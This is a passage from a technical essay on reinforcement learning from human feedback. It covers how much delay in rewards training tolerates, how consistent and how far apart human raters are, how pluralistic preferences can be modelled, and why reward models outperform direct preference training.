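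Developers can cap the weights, which makes the estimate less noisy but biased. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) finds the same trade-off in theory. When clipping keeps the noise from growing with delay, the delay still slows convergence because of the bias that clipping introduces. Choosing one limit for all the data is also hard. According to *Stale but Stable* (2026), a tight limit stops the policy from learning enough from fresh tokens, and a loose one lets stale tokens move the policy too far. The paper proposes tightening the limit only for stale tokens.

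### How much delay training tolerates

Researchers measure delay by the number of policy updates, so at a lag of 10, an answer comes from the policy as it was 10 updates earlier. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, where programs supply the rewards and slow generation causes the lag. *Asynchronous RLHF* is closer to the human case because it tests training on preferences. In its experiments, one policy generated $N$ batches, and all of them were scored before the next $N$ updates. With $N$ at 64, a developer who used human raters in the same way would stop for them only four times in a run of 256 updates.

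PPO did about as well with $N = 2$ batches as with one, but its win rate fell as $N$ rose to 64. Online DPO, which compares pairs of the policy's answers and uses no importance ratio, was the most robust method and the only one to learn a reasonable amount at $N = 64$. Larger policies also tolerated more delay.

*DORA* (2026) suggests that a lag of one update does little harm. Answers with that lag were correct 55.6% of the time, compared with 58.9% for fresh ones, but the gap disappeared among problems of equal difficulty. Harder problems had led to longer answers, which were more likely to finish after an update. This shows that slightly stale answers are as accurate as fresh ones, but not that a policy learns as much from them.

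Studies of learning find problems at larger lags. In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026), early improvement was slower at larger permitted lags, most clearly at a lag of 8. Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model at a lag of 10, with importance weights capped at 8. The effective sample size collapsed, followed by the model's accuracy. *GAC* (2026) reports that at a lag of 16, even strong methods for off-policy data finished 4 to 5 percentage points below on-policy training.

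Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, show that the tolerable delay depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the policy. They used GRPO, an algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average for the same prompt, and refreshed the policy that wrote the answers only every 8, 16 or 32 updates. Two small Llama models gave identical results:

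| Updates between refreshes | Learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Collapse at update 32 | Collapse at 64 | Stable | Stable |
| 16 | Collapse at 32 | Collapse at 64 | Collapse at 160 | Stable |
| 32 | Collapse at 32 | Collapse at 64 | Collapse at 160 | Collapse at 320 |

Doubling the interval roughly halves the largest safe learning rate. If halving the rate doubles the number of updates needed, it also doubles the number of judgments, so tolerating delay this way costs money. The runs that collapsed could improve at first, so a developer can't tell from early gains whether a run is stable.

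With better corrections, training works at longer lags. Huang and colleagues take smaller steps when the effective sample size is low and choose a baseline that minimizes the noise in the gradient. With a lag of 10, their method reached 71.6% on a mathematics test, compared with 72.0% for synchronous training, and used 93 GPU-hours instead of 134. It remained stable at a lag of 128. The method in *GAC* nearly matched on-policy accuracy at a lag of 16 and remained stable at 32, where ordinary GRPO collapsed.

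Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues found in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) that DPO can also work when the policy that generates responses is refreshed infrequently. On a mathematics test, refreshing it every 100 updates gave 58.9% accuracy, against 58.7% with a refresh at every update and 53.7% with none. On general instruction following, where a reward model supplied the scores, refreshing every 10 updates worked almost as well as refreshing at every update, but refreshing every 100 was too unstable. The second result is more relevant here because general instructions are closer to the work for which developers want human judgment.

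At one update every 33 seconds, a lag of 10 updates is about five and a half minutes and a lag of 128 is 70 minutes. Training could therefore handle a two-minute judgment with little trouble, but answers left overnight for people to judge would be nearly 900 updates old after eight hours. In practice, delays range from the reaction time of a person training a robot to the hours-long production cycles at the coding company Cursor. The limits may also be tighter with human reward than in these experiments, because one person's verdict is usually noisier than a program's check, and a small effective sample size leaves more of that noise in the update.

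### When the task itself takes hours

Language models increasingly work as agents, which use tools over many steps to complete a task. If an agent spends four hours on a programming task, a two-minute human judgment adds less than 1% to the wait. Reviewing four hours of work may take longer than that, but even a one-hour review would add only 25%, while in the example with short answers, people made each step many times longer. The labor is the bigger problem, because reviewing 512 such tasks for an hour each would take 512 hours of human work per step.

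Long tasks create lag even before anyone judges them. If the policy updates every ten minutes, a four-hour task is 24 updates old when it ends, and a one-hour review adds six more. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* counts the updates that pass while the policy generates an answer separately from those that pass while the finished answer waits. Human review adds to the second count.

Algorithms that compare several attempts at the same task make the delay worse. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that GRPO can't update on a group of attempts until the last one finishes. If people gave the rewards, it would also have to wait for them to score every attempt in the group.

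Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that agents could keep updating while long tasks run, since their method worked with infrequent refreshes. Huang and colleagues tested asynchronous training on mathematics problems that required up to five tool calls. It matched the best synchronous accuracy in 42 hours instead of 105. But they allowed a lag of only 2, because long tasks make training more fragile, and a run with capped weights alone collapsed even at that lag. None of these experiments used human reviewers, so they don't show how long people would need to judge an agent's work or how much of that delay training could absorb.

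## Consistency: noise, disagreement and shifting standards

If people could judge every answer cheaply and instantly, the case for the reward model would rest on the third premise, that individual judgments are too inconsistent to serve as rewards. A rater who gives the same answer a 4 on Monday and a 2 on Tuesday is making random errors. Two raters who split over every long answer, because one likes detail and the other doesn't, have a stable disagreement. A rater's standard may also shift, so that they praise a mediocre answer early in training and mark it down later, once the model can do better. Collecting more judgments will average out random errors, but it won't resolve a stable disagreement or stop a standard from shifting.

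### How often raters agree

Distinguishing random error from disagreement requires asking the same people the same question twice, which few studies do. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) reports one that did, using 800 machine translations of sentences from TED talks. Sixteen students fluent in German and English rated the translations on a five-point scale, and another 14 chose the better of two translations of the same sentence. A quarter of the items appeared twice.

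The study measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Between raters, alpha was about 0.23 for ratings and 0.24 for pairs. Raters' agreement with themselves averaged 0.40 for ratings and 0.51 for pairs, but with so few raters this difference was not statistically significant. The results give little support to the common belief that people are more consistent when comparing than when rating.

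Raters agreed with each other much less than they agreed with themselves, so some of their disagreement was stable rather than random error. Part of it came from differences in strictness, since putting every rater's scores on the same scale raised alpha from 0.23 to 0.28. Keeping only the eight most self-consistent raters raised it to 0.51.

RLHF datasets usually report agreement as a percentage, where random choices would agree 50% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues found that two labelers preferred the same summary 72% of the time. The researchers themselves agreed only 73% of the time, though this rose to about 95% for comparisons they had discussed with each other. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement for a newer preference dataset and cites 60% to 75% for comparison.

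Some published agreement figures are much higher because developers remove disagreements before measuring. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a weighted kappa of 0.89 for a dataset of 40,000 comparisons. (Kappa, like alpha, is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement.) But the developers had collected three to five labels per comparison, kept the three that agreed best, and dropped the comparison if even those were far apart. *HelpSteer2* (2024), on an earlier dataset in the series, reports that kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after reviewers checked the labels. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, analyzed the individual HelpSteer2 labels, including those for samples the developers had excluded. They found agreement of 0.389 on which answer people preferred, and 0.268 for another dataset, MultiPref.

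Individual raters can be far more erratic than these averages suggest. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a person who scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale. Another person gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a reworded version of it. The greeting scores are an example of what survey researchers call a non-attitude, where a person has no opinion but has to enter a number.

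### What random error costs

Suppose that each rater picks the better answer 73% of the time and that their errors are independent. A majority of three raters is then right 82% of the time. Getting to 95% takes 11 raters:

$$\sum_{k=6}^{11} \binom{11}{k}\, 0.73^k\, 0.27^{11-k} = 0.951$$

This would make live reward 11 times as expensive, but the estimate is too pessimistic because the 73% in the summary data measures agreement, not accuracy. If errors are independent, two people who are each right 83% of the time will agree only 72% of the time. At 83% accuracy, five raters are enough. Under the same assumptions, a majority of three labelers would agree with a researcher 78% of the time, close to the 77% that Stiennon and colleagues observed. Independent errors therefore fit their data well, although this check can't detect mistakes that labelers and researchers share.

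Live training doesn't need several raters per answer, because Williams's proof allows for randomness in the reward. Errors that average zero for every answer make each update noisier but don't change the average update.

Verdicts of 1 and 0 don't quite fit this description, because a mistake about a good answer can only lower its reward. These errors shrink the average gradient without reversing it. In the earlier policy with two answers, suppose A deserves a 1 and B a 0. With a baseline of 0.5, a correct verdict gives a gradient estimate of 0.25 and a wrong one gives −0.25. If the rater is right 73% of the time, the average is 0.115, which has the right sign but only 46% of the size it would have with a perfect rater. The policy therefore needs about 2.2 times as many judgments to move as far. The average of 11 estimates has the right sign whenever at least six verdicts are correct, which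 again happens 95% of the time. Averaging the estimates thus works like a majority vote in which each verdict can be about a different sample.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) reports the same pattern for models trained on programming tasks with artificial errors in the rewards. The outcome of training depends on the chance that a correct answer passes minus the chance that an incorrect one does, which is 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46 in the example. Errors mainly slow learning as long as this difference is positive, but training makes the model worse if it is negative.

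These results assume random errors. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) disputes the broader claim that training tolerates noisy rewards, partly because a program that checks answers makes the same mistake every time. People's errors can also be biased in one direction. In one dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of raters scored prompts 13 points lower on average. Removing inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the gap in scores may be an artifact, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. But if inconsistent raters really are more lenient, adding more of them won't correct the average.

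A reward model averages out random error as well, and it does so before the policy starts training. If 11 similar comparisons go 8 to 3, the reward model learns a gap of about 1 point and returns that gap every time, without the noise of a single verdict. It also learns any error the raters share. If they tend to prefer whichever answer sounds more confident, every reward will include a bonus for confidence. Live raters would give the same bonus, but a developer who noticed it could change the raters' instructions the next day, while the reward model would keep the bonus until someone retrained it.

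Random error is therefore a weak reason to avoid asking people for every reward. It increases the number of judgments needed by a modest factor, which matters mostly because that number was already too large.

### When the standard moves with the learner

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people online to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. After each step, the trainer gave feedback on a slider from −50 (severe punishment) to 50 (generous praise).

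The dog's behavior was scripted. In the first two rounds, a "bad" dog walked straight through the green squares, an "alright" dog took a detour around them, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted path. In the third round, every dog took the detour. The trainers were therefore judging the same first step, and only the dog's history differed:

| Earlier behavior | Mean feedback on the same step | Median |
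|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People praised the step when it was an improvement and punished it otherwise. MacGlashan and colleagues argue that such feedback resembles an advantage more than a reward. If crossing the green squares is worth 0, the detour 6 and the shortest path 10, the detour has an advantage of +6 for the bad dog and −4 for the good one, which matches the signs in the table. For the alright dog, the advantage is 0, but people punished that dog too, perhaps because they wanted progress and were annoyed not to get it.

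A fixed reward function assigns one number to each action in each situation, so it can't represent this feedback. If it were fitted to all three groups, it would score the step at about −6, which describes none of them. If it were fitted only to feedback on a bad dog, it would keep rewarding the detour after the dog had learned to do better. Once the dog always takes the shortest path, that path's advantage is zero, so a trainer whose feedback follows the advantage stops praising it. A reward function fitted to those zeros would give the best path no reward, and the dog could unlearn it.

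A policy gradient can use the same feedback directly, because a trainer who judges each action against the learner's usual behavior has already subtracted a baseline. MacGlashan and colleagues built a live training algorithm, COACH, on this idea. For this kind of inconsistency, a person giving live feedback has an advantage over a reward model fitted to ratings.

Training reward models on comparisons avoids much of the problem of shifting standards. If a rater becomes stricter about both answers by the same amount, they still choose the same one. The contractors who label text also usually don't see the model improve, so their standards probably shift less than those of a dog trainer, who watches the dog get better. Comparisons don't help if raters change their criteria, though. Raters might choose the more accurate answer until every answer is accurate, and then start choosing by style.

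### When people want different things

Much of the disagreement in preference data comes from taste. Zhang and colleagues found that raters' preferences diverged on 39% of the comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In a sample of these disagreements, length played a part in about 40%, while errors in the answers played a part in only 14% to 24%. For example, one question was about whether to give a gold or a silver necklace. One answer was 356 words long and the other was 53, and people can reasonably want either.

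Expertise doesn't remove such differences. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to mental-health prompts after a 90-minute session on how to use the scales. Only about 27% of the variation in ratings reflected differences between the responses. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 out of 5 for clarity about their limits, because those responses didn't remind users that they were talking to an AI. Another was satisfied if a response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. The average of their scores reflects a standard that neither of them holds. Three raters are too few to show how common such disagreement is, but it was largest on responses about psychosis, suicide and self-harm, where mistakes are especially dangerous.

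A single Bradley-Terry score can erase a minority entirely. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of users slightly prefer an answer without the grant, which is worth 1 point more to them, while for the other 20% an answer that mentions it is worth 10 points more. If everyone votes for the answer they prefer, the one without the grant wins 80% of comparisons, and the reward model learns a gap of

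$$\log \frac{0.8}{0.2} = 1.39.$$

Training then exaggerates the majority's preference. The policy that best balances reward against the KL penalty multiplies the starting odds of the majority answer by $e^{1.39/\beta}$. With $\beta$ at 1, a policy that started with even odds would end up with the same 80-20 split as the users. With $\beta$ at 0.1, it would mention the grant about once in a million answers.

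Yet mentioning the grant is better on average, by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points. The comparisons lost this information because they record which answer a person prefers but not by how much. Live comparisons would lose it too. Numerical ratings could preserve it, but only if 10 points meant the same thing to everyone. This is true whether a reward model learned the average rating or a policy gradient used the ratings live.

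Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, when raters compare all pairs equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule based on how often each option beats the others. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, compare the best achievable average satisfaction with the average satisfaction a training method achieves. In the worst case, the ratio of the first to the second grows exponentially for RLHF with how sharply people's choices follow their preferences. It grows only linearly for Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a policy to win at least half its comparisons, on average, against any rival policy.

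Some preferences don't fit any set of scores. For example, a third of people might rank three answers in the order 1, 2, 3, another third in the order 2, 3, 1, and the rest in the order 3, 1, 2. Answer 1 then beats 2, 2 beats 3, and 3 beats 1, each by two to one. No scores can match these majorities, because they would need $r_1 > r_2 > r_3 > r_1$. The Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts that each answer in a pair has a 50% chance of being preferred. Training on live comparisons may not settle on one answer either, because the policy could keep moving around the cycle.

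*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, barring ties, scores can match every majority preference only if those preferences contain no cycles. In the paper's simulation, about 6% of the possible ways to divide people among rankings of three answers produced a cycle. Under the paper's model of random rankings, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. But a cycle may do no harm. In another of the paper's examples, a fourth answer beats all three in the cycle, so a policy can give that answer and ignore the rest.

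### Modeling a range of raters

Developers have to detect a split among raters before they can deal with it, and ordinary comparison data can hide it. If 80% of votes favor one answer, 20% of people may prefer the other, or everyone may prefer the same answer and vote wrongly 20% of the time. According to the survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), comparisons of two answers cannot identify hidden types of raters, and identifying them requires rankings of at least three answers.

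One approach is to have the reward model predict a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single number. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on data that mixed judgments of helpfulness with judgments of harmlessness. The spread of the predicted scores showed where the two goals conflicted. Penalizing answers with a wide spread also made the reward model much less likely to favor answers that comply with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

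Detecting ordinary disputes is harder. Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models could pick out the disputed comparison when given one disputed and one agreed. Guessing would be right half the time. Standard reward models, which give each answer a single score, were right 40% to 49% of the time, because they predicted about as strong a preference on disputed comparisons as on agreed ones. The best distributional model reached 65%, with a small loss in accuracy. That is still too unreliable for a developer who wants to treat disputed answers differently during training.

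Comparisons give little information about the spread of possible rewards for an answer. A common design predicts a mean and a variance for each answer, but doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) addresses this by adding coarse quality labels to the comparisons. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) allows distributions with several peaks, which suits cases where people split into groups with different views. Its predictions had multiple peaks more often for answers with polarized human ratings.

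Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, instead train several reward models and weight them so that the weighted share preferring each answer matches the share of people who prefer it. In the college example, a model with a weight of 0.8 would score leaving out the grant higher, and another with a weight of 0.2 would score mentioning it higher. Each would be used to train its own policy, and the chatbot could offer both answers or let users choose. In many of their tests, two to four reward models matched the vote shares better than any single model that always picks the majority's answer. That baseline is easy to beat on MultiPref, where the average majority was only 63%. A single Bradley-Terry model can also predict a 63-37 split, but a policy trained to maximize its score still gives everyone the majority's answer.

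Matching vote shares also requires several votes on each comparison. The three human-labeled datasets that Halpern and colleagues used averaged between 3.5 and 7.6 raters per comparison, so a developer would pay for several times as many labels to cover the same number of comparisons.

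## Generalization: getting more from the same judgments

The strongest argument for a reward model, apart from price, is that it can score outputs nobody has judged. This only works if judgments on some outputs predict judgments on others. A policy generalizes too, since making one answer more likely also affects similar answers. The argument therefore depends on a developer getting more from a fixed set of judgments by training a reward model first than by training the policy on them directly.

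### 800 rated translations

Kreutzer and colleagues made this comparison with the ratings that they had collected from students. Their system had learned to translate German into English from general text, and they wanted to adapt it to TED talks. They put the students' ratings on a common scale and averaged them, which gave one score for each of 800 translations. One version of the system trained directly on these scores, which made highly rated translations more likely. For another version, they first trained a network to predict the scores, then used its predictions as rewards for new translations. They also repeated both methods with automatic scores, which measure a translation's overlap with a human-written reference. The results are in BLEU points, where higher is better:

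| Training method | Source of the scores | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | None | 27.0 |
| Directly on 800 scored translations | Students | 27.5 |
| Directly on 800 scored translations | Automatic | 27.5 |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward model | Students | 28.1 |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward model | Automatic | 28.2 |
| Reinforcement learning with a true score for every new translation | Automatic | 32.5 |

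Direct training on only 800 judgments improved the policy by 0.5 points. Training with the reward model improved it by 1.1 points, even though the model ranked translations poorly. On translations it hadn't seen, the correlation between its ranking and a standard measure of translation errors was only about 0.22 in strength, where 1 would be perfect.

The shortage of ratings mattered far more than the noise in them. Automatic scores for the same translations did hardly any better than the students' averaged ratings, but a true score for every new translation raised the gain to 5.5 points, five times the gain with the students' reward model. That result overstates the benefit, because the reward and the test both measured overlap with a reference, but it suggests that the reward model captured only a small part of what a good reward could provide.

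The reward model also had data that the direct method lacked. To keep it from overfitting the 800 ratings, Kreutzer and colleagues added 90,000 translations of general text with automatic scores, and about four in five training batches came from this extra data. Some of what the reward model learned about good translation therefore came from reference translations rather than the students' ratings. The paper reports no run with a reward model trained only on the extra data, so it is unclear how much of the 1.1 points came from the students' ratings.

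Another difference is that the direct method could only change the probability of translations that an earlier system had written, while reinforcement learning drew five new translations of each sentence. Part of the reward model's lead may come from those new translations, but they are useless for training unless something scores them. Live raters could do it, but each update used 100 translations, five for each of 20 sentences, so rating 800 translations would have been enough for only eight updates.

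### Why the advantage is puzzling

Reward models often beat direct training even when both methods learn from exactly the same labels. This is odd in light of the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, which states that processing data cannot increase the information it carries about its source. Let $H$ be people's preferences, $D$ the recorded labels and $\hat{r}$ the reward model trained on them. Then

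$$I(H; \hat{r}) \le I(H; D)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. A choice between two answers carries at most one bit, so 92,900 comparisons carry at most 92,900 bits about what people prefer. This stays true however many outputs the reward model goes on to score. The language model underneath it already knows something about human preferences from its training text, but the policy usually starts from the same model and knows the same things.

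Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove a sharper version of the puzzle. A policy can double as a reward model if the reward for an answer is the logarithm of its probability, $r(x,y) = \log \pi(y \mid x)$. Direct training then fits the policy to the comparisons in one stage, using the Bradley-Terry loss. RLHF fits a separate reward model with the same loss, then looks for the policy that maximizes this reward plus a bonus for keeping answers varied. The best policy for that objective is

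$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(r(x,y)\big).$$

Suppose the reward model can represent exactly the same reward functions as the policy. RLHF and direct training then fit the same function, $\log \hat{\pi}$, and the second stage of RLHF turns it into $\exp(\log \hat{\pi}) = \hat{\pi}$, the policy that direct training had already found. For example, if a prompt has only two possible answers and people prefer A to B 73% of the time, the reward model learns a reward for A that is 1 higher than the reward for B. The best policy for that reward gives A 73% of the time, the same result that direct training reaches in one step.

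A second theorem extends this result to training with a KL penalty. The one-stage method in that case is DPO, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Both theorems assume perfect optimization, and the second also assumes that the policy can represent the ideal solution. Developers often build the policy and the reward model from the same language model, which makes the assumption of matching functions more plausible.

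### Testing explanations on summaries

In practice, the two-stage method still did better. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia language models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters on 92,900 human comparisons of Reddit summaries, using the same starting model, comparisons, optimizer and settings for both methods. Offline DPO trained directly on the human comparisons. For the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model trained on the same comparisons ranked them, and DPO trained on the highest- and lowest-ranked summaries. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the gap stayed about the same when they used fewer human comparisons. Online training also improved a policy that had finished offline training, without new human labels.

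Swamy and colleagues then tried to explain the gap. One possible explanation is that extra examples make the problem easier even if they are redundant, as extra filled squares do in Sudoku. But when they nearly tripled the online training set by adding prompts, the win rate barely changed. Another is that offline training fails to keep the policy close to the starting model. But both versions used the same form of regularization, and earlier researchers had found that adding a KL penalty to DPO did not fully close the gap.

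Reward models might instead generalize better to unfamiliar outputs. In best-of-$n$ tests, they picked better summaries than the rewards implied by policies did. But they also predicted choices better on data similar to their training data, so an advantage on unfamiliar outputs can't be the whole explanation.

Another possibility is that reward models make better use of varied data, since the human comparisons included summaries from many systems. To test this, Swamy and colleagues built a narrower dataset from the starting policy's summaries and had GPT-4o label it. Online training still improved a finished offline policy. But when both methods began from the starting policy, their results were about equal. Swamy and colleagues did not find this surprising, because the online method only relabeled the same policy's summaries using a learned judge instead of GPT-4o.

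Swamy and colleagues doubt that online training helps because a policy learns more from judgments of its own current outputs, but this result also fits that explanation. Online training should lose that advantage when the offline data are already on-policy, and it did. They object that scores from a reward model add no information about people, wherever the outputs come from. That's true, but the same information may be easier to learn from when it concerns outputs that the policy is likely to produce.

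### When judging is simpler than writing

Swamy and colleagues favor the explanation that judging is simpler to learn than producing, a difference known as the generation-verification gap. A person can judge a route through a maze just by checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but they need to know which way to turn at every junction to produce one.

Writing text is similar. A reward model scores a finished answer, but a policy chooses one token at a time, so it has to anticipate how good the rest of the answer could be. In the setting of the first theorem, the ideal policy's score for adding token $a$ to the text $s$ is

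$$Q(s,a) = \log \sum_{y \text{ beginning with } s,a} \exp\big(r(y)\big).$$

Even if $r$ is a simple function, $Q$ combines its values over every possible ending. Direct training has to learn $Q$ from the comparisons, whereas RLHF learns $r$ from them and then uses reinforcement learning to compute a policy from $r$.

The advantage also depends on how neural networks learn. If they tend to need fewer examples to learn simpler functions, a reward model can learn a simple reward from relatively few labels, and reinforcement learning only has to search the policies that are optimal for such rewards. Swamy and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, direct training would find the same policy if its search were limited to those policies. They know of no practical way to limit it except by training a reward model first.

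This explanation is consistent with the data processing inequality, because the two-stage method adds no information about people. It assumes that their preferences follow a fairly simple rule and uses computing power to work out what that rule implies for writing.

If the explanation is right, the reward model's advantage should disappear on tasks where judging is as complex as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested two such tasks. In the first, the policy wrote two-word summaries, which require almost no planning. GPT-4o wrote the training examples and judged the results. Online training improved the win rate of an offline policy by only about 1 percentage point.

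The second test used ROUGE-L instead of human preferences. ROUGE-L measures how many words of a summary appear in the same order in a reference summary. A perfect judge would need to know the reference for every post, and a policy with that knowledge could copy it. Online training did not improve the offline policy. A second pass of offline training raised its score slightly, so the policy still had room to improve.

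The explanation predicts both results, but they could have other causes. Two-word summaries may be too short to show that one policy is better than another. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model could not see the reference for a new post, so its scores may have been inaccurate. The explanation also predicts that the gap will vanish with enough human comparisons, because a directly trained policy would eventually learn everything it needs. Swamy and colleagues saw no sign of this, which they attribute to having too little data.

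### Reward models as large as the policy

A network's size limits what it can represent, but a large network can still learn a simple function. Judging can therefore be much simpler than generating even though developers often use reward models as large as the policy. In the best-of-$n$ tests by Swamy and colleagues, reward models much smaller than the policy chose summaries about as well as ones of the same size, and larger ones were no better. InstructGPT also used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to train a policy with 175 billion.

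A reward model can still be too weak. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) compare RLHF and DPO when a model can't represent the function it is supposed to learn. If only the policy is too limited, RLHF does at least as well as DPO, even with unlimited data. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO does at least as well as RLHF. If both are too limited, either method can do better. Experiments with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model fit the first two predictions. RLHF did better when they froze the first half of the policy's layers, and DPO did better when they froze most of the reward model.

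Shi and colleagues also show how a simple reward can save labels. Suppose that answers have $d$ features and that people care about only $k$ of them. In a two-token task that they construct, the reward model's error after $n$ comparisons is at most on the order of

$$\frac{k \log d}{n}, \qquad \text{compared with} \qquad \frac{d}{n}$$

for DPO. The reason is that the reward depends on only a few features, but the value of a first token also depends on what might follow it, which can involve all of them.

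The saving is larger when fewer features matter. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that an effective reward model can rely on 4.2% to 7.5% of its features. If people care about 50 features out of 1,000, then $k \log d$ is about 345, so the reward model would need roughly a third as many comparisons as DPO, ignoring constants. Even this estimate is optimistic, because the method that achieves it is hard to compute and the efficient alternative has a weaker guarantee.

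In one set of experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, reward models did better than the rewards implied by DPO when labels were scarce. Developers may save far more labels if they also choose which comparisons people judge. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) used fewer than 20,000 labels to match ordinary RLHF with 200,000, by updating the reward model throughout training and selecting informative comparisons.

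### Tasks that are hard to judge

Judging an answer can be harder than producing one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) gives the example of finding two graphs (networks of points and lines) with different structures. Producing such a pair is trivial, because any two graphs with different numbers of lines have different structures. Checking an arbitrary pair can be much harder. In general, a task with many correct answers is easier to do, because one good answer is enough, but a judge has to handle every borderline case. This is a concern for RLHF, since most requests to a chatbot have many good answers.

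The evidence is better for mathematics. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested three leading models on their own solutions to difficult problems, with human annotators deciding which steps were correct. It reports that the share of steps a model judged correctly was higher than the share it had written correctly on all but a few problems. But a model that approved every step would judge exactly as many steps correctly as it had written correctly, so the result shows only that models can catch some of their own mistakes.

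It is uncertain whether this carries over to matters of taste. *The Future of Facts* (2026) distinguishes gaps in factual tasks, such as the gap between recognizing a name and recalling it, from gaps in computational and aesthetic tasks. Aesthetic quality is hard to measure objectively, so the gap in aesthetic tasks is also hard to measure. But much of what developers want from human feedback, such as judgments of tone and style, is at least partly aesthetic.

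### Wording and meaning

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents a more direct challenge. It compares ordinary reward models with implicit ones, which compute the reward from a policy's own probabilities, as DPO does. Implicit reward models often predict human choices less accurately. Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model can learn to recognize good answers without learning to write them, so the greater difficulty of writing them, known as the generation-verification gap, doesn't explain the lower accuracy.

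The proof depends on the fact that an implicit reward measures how much more likely an answer has become since the start of training:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

With $\beta$ at 0.1, 1 extra point of reward can make an answer about 22,000 times more likely. If the language model initially had a one in a trillion chance of writing a correct answer, the extra point raises that chance to about one in 45 million. The reward model can score correct answers higher, but the language model will almost never write one.

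Razin and colleagues confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a graph once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one can be very hard. Their implicit reward model did not produce any valid routes, even though it could tell valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the ordinary reward model.

Razin and colleagues attribute this to implicit reward models relying too much on wording. An ordinary reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole answer, which tends to be similar for answers with similar meanings. An implicit one adds up the log probabilities of specific tokens. Training it to prefer one way of agreeing with a statement can lower the reward for another, because the two wordings compete for the same probability. In one test, both kinds learned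 to prefer responses that agreed with a statement over ones that disagreed. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the ordinary reward models were still right every time, while the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time.

This weakens one piece of evidence for the account by Swamy and colleagues, who attributed the lower accuracy of implicit reward models to the difficulty of learning to write. It doesn't refute their explanation of why RLHF produces better policies, and Razin and colleagues accept that the generation-verification gap may contribute to RLHF's advantage. A reward model's accuracy at predicting choices is also an imperfect guide to the quality of the resulting policy. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), reward models that differed markedly in how well they predicted preferences led to policies of similar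 quality across 12 simulated control tasks.

Razin and colleagues also tested how far reward models generalize beyond their training data. They trained both kinds on either chat or mathematics, using six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Guessing would be right 50% of the time:

| Trained on | Tested on | Ordinary | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat answers | 75.2% | 64.6% |
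| Chat | Paraphrased or translated chat answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New answers from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics in a different style | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

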